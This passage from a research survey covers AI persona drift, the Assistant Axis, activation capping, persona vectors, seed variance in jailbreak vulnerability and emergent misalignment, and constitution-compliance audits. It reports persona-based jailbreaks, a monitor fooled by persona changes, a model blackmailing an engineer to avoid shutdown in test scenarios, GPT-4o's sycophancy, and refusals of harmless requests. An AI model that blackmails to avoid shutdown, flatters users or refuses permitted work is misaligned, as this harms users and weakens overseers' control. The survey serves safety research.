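Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used this approach to locate the default assistant persona among the other characters a model can play. They studied Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 characters, including an editor, a gamer, an oracle and a ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. The models answered 240 questions under each prompt, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gave 1,200 responses per character. The models also answered the questions in their default assistant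 persona.

A judge model marked whether each response took on the character fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations at each model's middle layer, separately for full and partial role-play, and computed the principal components of these averages. Capturing 70% of the variance took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

In all three models, the leading component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The characters' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. The default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from one end of this component, but nearer the middle on the next nine.

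Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default assistant minus the average for all characters the model fully played. They recommend this difference over the leading component because the leading component may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default assistant was not at one end of the leading component.

The axis seems to exist in some form before post-training. When the researchers steered base models along it, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character the model has already learned to simulate.

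### Which conversations move a model

Earlier research on drift looked at personas assigned in a prompt. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. They attributed this to the model paying less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grew. A default persona has no such prompt, so Lu and colleagues tested whether it would drift too.

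They had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users who wanted help with code, help with writing, emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. Each simulated user held 100 conversations per subject with each tested model, and each conversation ran for up to 15 turns. The models mostly stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat in the writing ones. All three tested models moved well away from that end in conversations about emotional support and philosophy, whichever model played the user.

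| Messages that kept the model near the assistant end | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a specific task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a particular authorial voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

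The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

These figures don't compare the two influences directly. If a user stays on one distressing subject, successive messages will resemble one another, and each can predict a low position without predicting any further movement. A direct test would keep the latest message the same and vary the earlier conversation.

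One of their conversations suggests that a model can return to its default. The researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it consistently gave unethical advice at first. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

The speed of the change may differ between models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. They found that a theatrical mode, which normally accompanies role-play and stories, sometimes appeared in the default assistant when users expressed strong emotions. Gemma 3 4B entered it immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Personas assigned in a prompt also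 kept many features of the default assistant, so a model that takes on another character doesn't entirely lose its usual one.

### Position, harmful replies and steering

To test whether position matters for safety, Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations in which one of the 275 characters answered an unrelated question. They continued each conversation with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time. Models complied more often when their first reply had been further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variance in compliance rates between openings.

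Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, but distance from that end alone predicted harm poorly. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon complied with harmful requests much more often. Leaving the default persona allows harmful behaviour but doesn't make it inevitable.

Steering provides stronger evidence that the axis affects behaviour. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still identified itself as Alibaba's language model. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it described being born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

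The researchers also tried 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that worked by assigning the model a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same requests without the character. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful replies to the jailbreaks.

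A behavioural score can show that a model answers two prompts differently, but not which internal change is responsible. In these experiments, the weights and prompt stayed the same and only the activations changed, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour. This doesn't show that all natural drift has the same cause.

### Limiting activations

Constant steering may make a model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when a model's position falls below a threshold τ. It replaces the activations *h* with

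*h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

In the two-number example, a threshold of 3 would leave a response at 3.4 unchanged. The response at 1.2 would move by 1.8 along the axis, from (3, 2) to (4.44, 0.92), which brings it to the threshold. Its activations in other directions would stay the same.

The researchers tried many thresholds and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best settings applied the cap to eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, with the threshold at the 25th percentile of all recorded positions. That threshold was close to the default assistant's average position, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary responses as well as extreme ones.

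With these settings, harmful replies to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary. The researchers chose the settings partly based on results from these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. After a 60% reduction, the jailbreaks would still work about 26 to 35% of the time, given their original success rates.

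Capping also helped in several longer conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of AI mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen expressed doubt and gave more measured advice. But the messages were fixed in advance, so we can't tell from the replay how the user would have reacted to the better replies.

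### Persona vectors for individual traits

The Assistant Axis shows how far a model has moved from its default persona, but not which traits have changed. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for measuring individual traits. They give a model opposite instructions, such as to be impolite or to be polite, and ask it the same questions under both. They then compute the persona vector by taking the model's average activations for responses that show the trait and subtracting the average for those that don't.

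Researchers can then measure how a prompt moves the model along such a direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with a related method in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. The researchers found a direction that predicted which of two tasks a model would choose. When prompts gave the models new tastes, such as a love of cheese, movement along this direction correlated with the changes in their choices at about 0.95. In Gemma, steering the two tasks in opposite directions could raise the probability of choosing one of them from about 1% to 99%.

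Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can move a model along the same kind of direction. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to predict and control personality changes caused by fine-tuning on narrow tasks. Some fine-tuning has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the activations in every conversation. If training on insecure code adds a vector pointing towards malice, that would explain why it can affect unrelated conversations.

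Developers might prevent such changes by adding an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning, which makes training less likely to build the trait into the weights. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this on data chosen to teach such traits. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the traits' frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the vectors kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the traits. It also usually made the models' responses to harmful requests safer, but not when the researchers targeted sycophancy in Llama. Each result came from a single run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

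Some traits are difficult to measure this way. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract vectors for 53 traits in Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if a model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if steering could strengthen it, and intractable if the method failed. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering raised their scores by only 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they were already high.

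The two models differed more on general personality. Of 19 traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. For "evil", gpt-oss refused to produce the examples that the method needs. A vector that the researchers then took from a fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss also worked in the original. Failing to extract a direction therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

A vector can also become less reliable outside the setting in which researchers extracted it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) warns of this risk for developers who use vectors to monitor traits in unfamiliar data. Gilg and colleagues found a related problem with personas. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones on their preference direction under the default assistant, but harmful tasks scored higher when they assigned an evil persona. The direction tracked what the current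 persona preferred, so a safety monitor that treated a high score as a sign of good values would fail when the persona changed.

### Drift in coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns, but real coding sessions can be far longer. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with up to 2,484 user turns each. At various points in a session, they copied its context and asked a model an unrelated question, leaving the original unchanged. For example, a model might deny having a favourite programming language in a new conversation but choose Python after a long session.

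A judge model rated how well each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. The researchers subtracted the score after the session from the score after meaningless filler of the same length, so a positive gap means that the session's content had moved the model away from that manner. On one session, 17 of 23 models had gaps of at least 0.30. A model's developer was a poor predictor of how much it would change. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no change. In a later test of newer models, the gaps were 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

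Much of the change happened early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of an agent's work, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same level by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the average gap shrank slightly over time. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had almost the same effect as the real ones. Much of this variation therefore seems to depend more on the kind of context than on the session's length, so "drift" may be a misleading name for it.

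The size of the effect depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, but with all five judges the gaps were larger for Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Expressing a preference is harmless in itself, and answers to simple factual questions hardly changed. But several Claude models became less likely to follow an instruction to output a single command with no introduction.

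A short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. But the reminder stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, so it partly supplied the answer the judge would reward.

### What a single axis misses

Ding and colleagues also tried to restore Qwen 3 32B's usual manner by steering it back along the Assistant Axis. This restored its position on the axis but not its manner, and the judge's score fell by 0.24. They steered only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several layers to be useful, so steering more layers might have worked better.

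*Social Priors* (2026) studied how training on different descriptions of AI users affects a model's trust and cooperation. All four kinds of training moved the model away from the assistant end of the axis. But when the researchers capped several layers using Lu and colleagues' method, the model's new views and choices stayed the same. The training had evidently changed something that the axis doesn't control.

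The axis also depends on the language of the conversation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it separately in 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Their English axis closely reproduced the published one, with a similarity of 0.964. For the other languages, similarity to their English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

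Random variation in the method explains only part of this difference, since two separate extractions in Swahili matched at 0.886. Imperfect translation could also contribute, because a language model translated all the prompts and no person checked them. Languages with less text on the web tended to match English less well, though Chinese was an exception.

Capping with a threshold based on English would treat normal behaviour in other languages as drift, because the default assistant's average position was below that threshold in all 30 other languages studied. Yoo and colleagues also steered the model away from the assistant end during jailbreaks in nine languages. The model gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often when they used a language's own axis than when they used the English one. The difference was small, so the English axis still captured much of the relevant behaviour.

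### Why positions are not comparable between models

Neither the Assistant Axis nor persona vectors put different models on a common scale. Each network learns its own internal coordinates, and the number of coordinates can differ. A position of 3 in both Qwen and Llama therefore doesn't mean that the two models are equally close to the assistant persona.

Rescaling the positions would not solve the problem for the Assistant Axis, because its definition uses each model's own default. Suppose one model is honest by default and another flatters its users. Each would lie near the assistant end of its own axis when behaving normally. The axis can show that a model has departed from its usual behaviour, but the variance between models' positions on it would not measure how much their characters differ.

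Researchers can instead compare each model's default with a shared list of traits. Lu and colleagues did this with 240 traits and found that Gemma's default was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic and patient. To measure between-model variation this way, researchers would need many more models and repeated extractions with different questions. They would also need to check the results against behaviour, since two networks could represent "patient" differently.

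The three models in the original study were also much less capable than frontier models, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of most leading commercial models, so they can't check whether those models have a similar axis or whether capping would work as well. Their developers could run these tests and publish the results alongside behavioural scores.

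## Differences between versions and between training runs

Each model in the earlier experiments was a single set of weights, and those weights depend partly on chance. A random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so running the same training twice with different seeds would produce two somewhat different models. Developers normally release only one. A difference between two released models may therefore come from their data, size, training methods or chance, and most comparisons do not separate these four causes.

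### What released models can identify

Training runs nest within recipes, and recipes nest within families. If a tester uses enough prompts and samples to remove the measurement noise, a model's score is

*Y* = μ + *F* + *R* + *T*.

Here μ is the average over all models, and *F* is the difference between a family's average and μ. *R* is the difference between a recipe's average and its family's average, and *T* is the difference between a training run and its recipe's average. If these effects are independent, the expected squared difference between two models depends on whether they share a family or a recipe.

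| What the two models share | Expected squared difference | Can outsiders estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2(σ²_F + σ²_R + σ²_T) | Yes |
| The family | 2(σ²_R + σ²_T) | Yes, if the family has several versions |
| The family and the recipe | 2σ²_T | Rarely, because developers seldom release two runs |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives twice the family variance. Adding more prompts can't separate the recipe variance from the run variance, because each recipe has only one released run.

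Real families also fit the model imperfectly. Developers release versions in order and try to improve on the last one, so versions aren't random draws from a fixed population. For example, the agent records show trends with release date. Some versions also share a pre-training run and differ only in post-training, which makes them more alike than two models trained from scratch.

### Training the same recipe again

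Separating the effects of a training recipe from those of a particular run requires training the same recipe several times. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this with small open models of 1 billion parameters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from 25 collections of pre-training data, each with three pre-training runs that differed only in the seed. They then applied the same safety training to each model in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 harmful requests, disguised in various ways, 20 times.

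The researchers divided the variance in how often the models failed to refuse.

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pre-training run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Order of post-training examples | 19% | 11–37% |

A tester with only one model per dataset would have attributed all of this variation to the data. By these estimates, two models trained on the same data typically differ about 70% as much as two models trained on different data (√0.51 = 0.71). Comparing one model from each of two datasets ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models trained on each dataset.

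Chance probably matters less in comparisons of commercial models than it did in this experiment. The 25 recipes differed only in their pre-training data, whereas companies also change the size, the post-training and much else between versions, so the recipe should account for more of the variation. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on frontier models, for which a single training run is extremely expensive.

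Chance had a larger effect on which requests a model failed to refuse. The researchers calculated each model's failure rate on every request and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. When only the post-training order differed, the correlation was 0.984. A different pre-training run on the same data lowered it to 0.811, and different data lowered it slightly further, to 0.779. Much of the remaining correlation exists because some requests are hard for every model to refuse.

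The data therefore strongly influenced how often a model failed, but the particular run had more influence on where it failed. The profiles were distinctive enough to match all 75 pre-training runs to their second post-trained copy, and 50 random requests were enough 98% of the time. In Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings, a model's particular reactions also distinguished it from other models. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that some of those reactions could be accidents of training that repeating the recipe would not reproduce.

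Fixing the seed doesn't prevent these chance differences. The researchers repeated one pre-training run twice with its original seed, but small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations accumulated. Models from these reruns correlated at only 0.844 with one another and with models from the original run, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to 0.984.

The models were small, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, although human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern. The gap between models that shared a training run and models that shared only the data was just as clear at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but those sizes are too small to support predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

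### Repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, so researchers can repeat it on larger models. Several have done so to study emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code leads a model to express harmful aims in unrelated conversations.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated the experiment with a second seed. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The size of the effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

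Seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. The other five gave these results.

| Model | Effect with first seed | Effect with second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3 30B Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

A researcher who trained Llama 3.1 70B only once could have concluded that it was vulnerable or that it wasn't, depending on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B. That label depends partly on the significance threshold, since Llama's effect of 0.99 is not statistically significant but is almost the same size as Qwen's significant effect of 1.02.

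Based on the figures in the table, the standard deviation of the effect between seeds is about 0.7 points. About 73% of the variance is between models, but this falls to about 22% without DeepSeek-V3.1. Five models are too few to estimate this share reliably, especially as they are the five that showed an effect at least once. The second seed gave the larger effect in all five. If a seed puts the examples in the same order for every model, that order may explain some of the difference between seeds, and seeds would be partly crossed with models instead of nested within them.

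Larger models showed stronger effects (a correlation of 0.67 with size), which is evidence of a difference between models that persists across seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained the models on reckless medical advice and checked whether each became less truthful on TruthfulQA. For 10 of the 12 models, the answer was the same after both kinds of training. This suggests that vulnerability is a fairly stable property of a model, although with 12 models the association was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07).

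"Overtrained" in the paper's title refers to the finding that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The safe stopping point varied with the seed. In Qwen3 235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. The term describes the medical results less well, because all 12 models became misaligned after that training, and stopping early could not prevent it without losing much of the task.

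Another way to look for variation between runs is to change the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast the model learns at each stage. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice under several schedules. They looked for runs that had learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no clear case. The largest such difference in alignment shrank as they added test responses, which is consistent with most of it being measurement noise. Because they compared schedules, their result doesn't show how much runs vary when only the random seed changes. It does suggest that this training leads to similar overall behaviour under different schedules.

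Their other experiments show how much a fine-tuned model inherits from the earlier model. Before fine-tuning, they measured the network's internal activity on each test question and used it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment between questions. The narrow training made the models worse overall, but the earlier model partly determined which questions drew harmful answers.

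*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, or errors of judgement, in language models, and used three random seeds for each fine-tuned model to measure the effect of chance. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the biases depended more on the pre-trained model than on the instruction data.

Some traits vary between seeds much more than others. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a small Llama model differed only in the seed, and their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Random sampling of the responses may have added to that range. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. All three copies always reasoned in Greek, at about the same length. But the share of responses without the requested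 answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, and accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than any change of data or recipe in the experiment had produced. These results measure ability and format-following, so they are weak evidence about values, but they show that testing one seed can be enough for some traits and misleading for others.

### Compliance with a constitution

Developers now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, so testers can compare versions against a stated target. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. The 2026 audit *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and the Model Spec into 197. It used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a language model plays the user and tries over many turns to get the tested model to break a rule. A model then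 reviewed the suspicious transcripts to confirm the violations.

The results on Anthropic's constitution were as follows. The intervals treat each transcript as an independent trial.

| Model | Confirmed violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 of 200 | 15.0% | 11–21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 205 | 7.3% | 4–12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 204 | 4.4% | 2–8% |
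| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 238 | 2.9% | 1–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 205 | 2.0% | 1–5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33 of 267 | 12.4% | 9–17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 of 207 | 15.0% | 11–20% |

The family name alone is a poor guide to this score, because scores within the Claude family differ by up to 13 points, the same as the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A tester who compared GPT-5.2 with Sonnet 4 would have found no difference between the developers, but one who compared it with Sonnet 4.6 would have found that OpenAI's model broke the rules more than seven times as often.

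Google and OpenAI did not train their models to follow Anthropic's document, so a high violation rate for their models partly measures disagreement with Anthropic. On OpenAI's Model Spec, GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort broke the rules in 3.6% of transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 in 5.6% and Gemini 3 Pro in 6.1%. These rates are too close to tell apart with about 200 transcripts per model. Some of Sonnet 4.6's violations came from a conflict between the two documents. For example, it revealed a company's private instructions when a user asked about them directly, which OpenAI's rules forbid but which fits Anthropic's emphasis on honesty.

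OpenAI's models also improved on the Model Spec, from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 5.1% for GPT-5 and 3.6% for GPT-5.2. On both documents, a developer's older and newer models differed at least as much as recent models from different developers did.

The audit's other method, which searched for single messages that reliably triggered violations of the most important rules, showed no sign of the improvement that Petri had found. It confirmed 101 violations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 106 in Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5's violations were mostly refusals of harmless requests or one-sided political answers, while 72% of Sonnet 4.6's involved invented data. The search concentrates on whatever failure it can trigger most easily, so these counts aren't failure rates. But they show that a ranking of versions can depend on how the auditor looks for problems.

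*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* concludes that outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from training on the documents, better post-training in general or awareness of being tested. The biggest single improvement was from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, before Anthropic began the constitution training it has used since Opus 4.5. The next change, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models belong to different lines. Because each version has only one released run, the audit can't measure how much another run of the same recipe would have differed.

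### A change of character under one name

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was one of several that changed the model but kept its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within a year of its May 2024 launch, each involving new post-training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the April update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective.

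The update combined the reward based on users' ratings with other changes, including newer data and better use of memory. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the changes interacted, and OpenAI could not have predicted the result by testing each one alone.

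OpenAI's tests of the combined model also missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on those results. A stable score across versions shows only that the tested traits have stayed the same.

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about a day. In less than a week, users of "GPT-4o" could have encountered the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with different instructions. A researcher who averaged results across their conversations would have counted a difference between versions as variation within one model.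 Dated version names prevent this mistake, and Schreiber and Goldstein used one, GPT-4o-2024-08-06, in their experiment.

### Preferences about identity

Versions of one model family can also differ in how they describe themselves. In one experiment, researchers gave 13 models from six developers a system prompt that defined the model as, for example, its weights, its character, or all its running copies together. The models then rated, from 1 to 5, how they would feel about switching to each of the other definitions.

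Given a minimal prompt, 11 of the 13 models gave their highest rating to being a character. Their ratings across the definitions correlated at 0.83 on average. GPT-5.2's ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.35 with the other models' ratings, so it differed more from the rest than most rival developers' models differed from one another. GPT-4o favoured being a collective of running copies more than any other model did, while GPT-5.2 never chose that definition as its favourite, even when the system prompt assigned it.

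Versions of Claude also differed. When the researchers varied how much agency the definitions implied, Claude 3 Opus rated being a subject with real beliefs (3.8) above being a system that people can usefully describe as having preferences (3.5). Claude Opus 4.6 rated the first option 3.0 and the second 4.0. Developers train their models on how to talk about such questions, so the change may reflect a new policy on self-description more than a change in character. The value conflicts that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested are better evidence of differences between model families, because the models had to take a position on a user's problem.

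Within each model in the experiment, the assigned definition accounted for 15 to 55% of the variance in ratings, and the definition on offer accounted for 22 to 55%. When a prompt assigned one of the six full definitions, the models' first choice was to keep it 75 to 96% of the time, depending on the definition. A preference about identity can therefore look stable within a conversation but still change with the system prompt. These preferences are also self-reports, which predicted behaviour poorly in the questionnaire studies.

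### How far trained character carries over

A developer can isolate the effect of one part of a training recipe by starting from the same model and changing only that part, which comparisons of released versions can't do. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this at Anthropic, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They wanted to reduce misbehaviour in fictional scenarios that give a model an incentive to act unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

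Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%. However, training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit.

Training worked better on a quite different dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This dataset matched the best results on the original test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and it also improved results on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misbehaviour was about 1% when Claude rewrote the responses to fit the constitution as a final step, and 19% without that step. Two training recipes that look almost identical from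 outside could therefore produce very different versions.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a model similar to Haiku, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

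Some findings suggest that the trained character still depends on its usual setting. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the Claude persona. This interpretation would fit the persona selection model, although a change in wording can also alter answers for simpler reasons.

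Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, in which one method had narrow effects and others generalised. But those successes came from Anthropic's own tests of a limited set of failures, and Lindsey was writing after Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

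In terms of the variance analysis, training that generalizes changes a model's average across situations, while narrow training mainly changes how the model reacts to particular prompts. A test that resembles the training examples can't distinguish the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

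## What stable or fragile character means for alignment guarantees

An alignment guarantee is a claim, with stated conditions and confidence, that a system's rate of harmful conduct stays below some level. A useful safety claim has to state which uses it covers. A developer who published only Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the blackmail test would have made the model look safer than it was.

Some published conclusions take a different form. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The conclusion specifies the models, the date and the kind of harm, but a reader can't turn "very low" into a rate or check it against a count of failures.

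### Three claims about failure

How stable a model's character needs to be depends on what is guaranteed. In the table, a configuration is one combination of model version, system prompt, scaffold, tools and settings.

| Claim | Variation that matters | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average failure rate is low over a stated range of uses | Between prompts and between samples, which together set the margin of error | A random sample of prompts from that range |
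| The failure rate is low in each configuration | Between configurations, including the model's particular reactions to each | Enough tests of every configuration |
| No input causes a serious failure | Any variation at all | A proof, or controls outside the model |

The easiest guarantee to support is one about a model's average failure rate. If the true rate were 1%, a tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures on 299 independent prompts, so 299 prompts without a failure support a claim of "under 1%" with 95% confidence. Differences between models don't matter because the claim is about one model, and a high generalizability coefficient doesn't help because a test can rank models reliably even when all of them are unsafe.

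Making the same claim about each of 50 configurations takes far more testing. To have 95% confidence in all 50 results together, the tester needs 99.9% confidence in each, which requires 688 clean prompts per configuration, or 34,400 in total. If character hardly differed between configurations, results from one would also be evidence about the others, and the total could be much smaller. But the tester has to show that the differences are small before relying on this.

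A low average failure rate limits how common bad configurations can be. If a system fails in 0.1% of uses overall, at most 1% of uses can come from configurations that fail 10% of the time or more. However, that 1% could be all of one customer's use.

Sampling a model's outputs cannot show that it never fails. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the model could produce any harmful text, however rarely. Users can also write inputs that no tester thought of. The activation limits that Lu and colleagues tested made harmful replies rarer but did not eliminate them. An absolute guarantee has to be based on something other than character, such as a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the model cannot reach the systems it might damage.

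### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose models A and B each fail in 1% of responses. Model A fails 1% of the time on each prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. All of A's variation is between responses to the same prompt, and all of B's is between prompts. The within-prompt correlation, or the correlation between failures in two responses to the same prompt, is 0 for A and 1 for B.

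Real models probably fall in between. Model M below has a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, and its failure rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Outcome for a random prompt | A | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of ten responses fails | 9.6% | 2.9% | 1% |
| A second response fails after the first has failed | 1% | 50.5% | 100% |
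| At least two of three copies fail | 0.03% | 0.84% | 1% |

For A, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%, and the chance that at least two of three copies fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

Retries can help or hurt, depending on who makes them. A user who notices a failure and asks again will nearly always get a good answer from A, but never from B. An attacker who wants a harmful answer from A can keep sending the same prompt, with an even chance of success within 69 tries. Repeating a prompt doesn't help against B, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it every time and share it.

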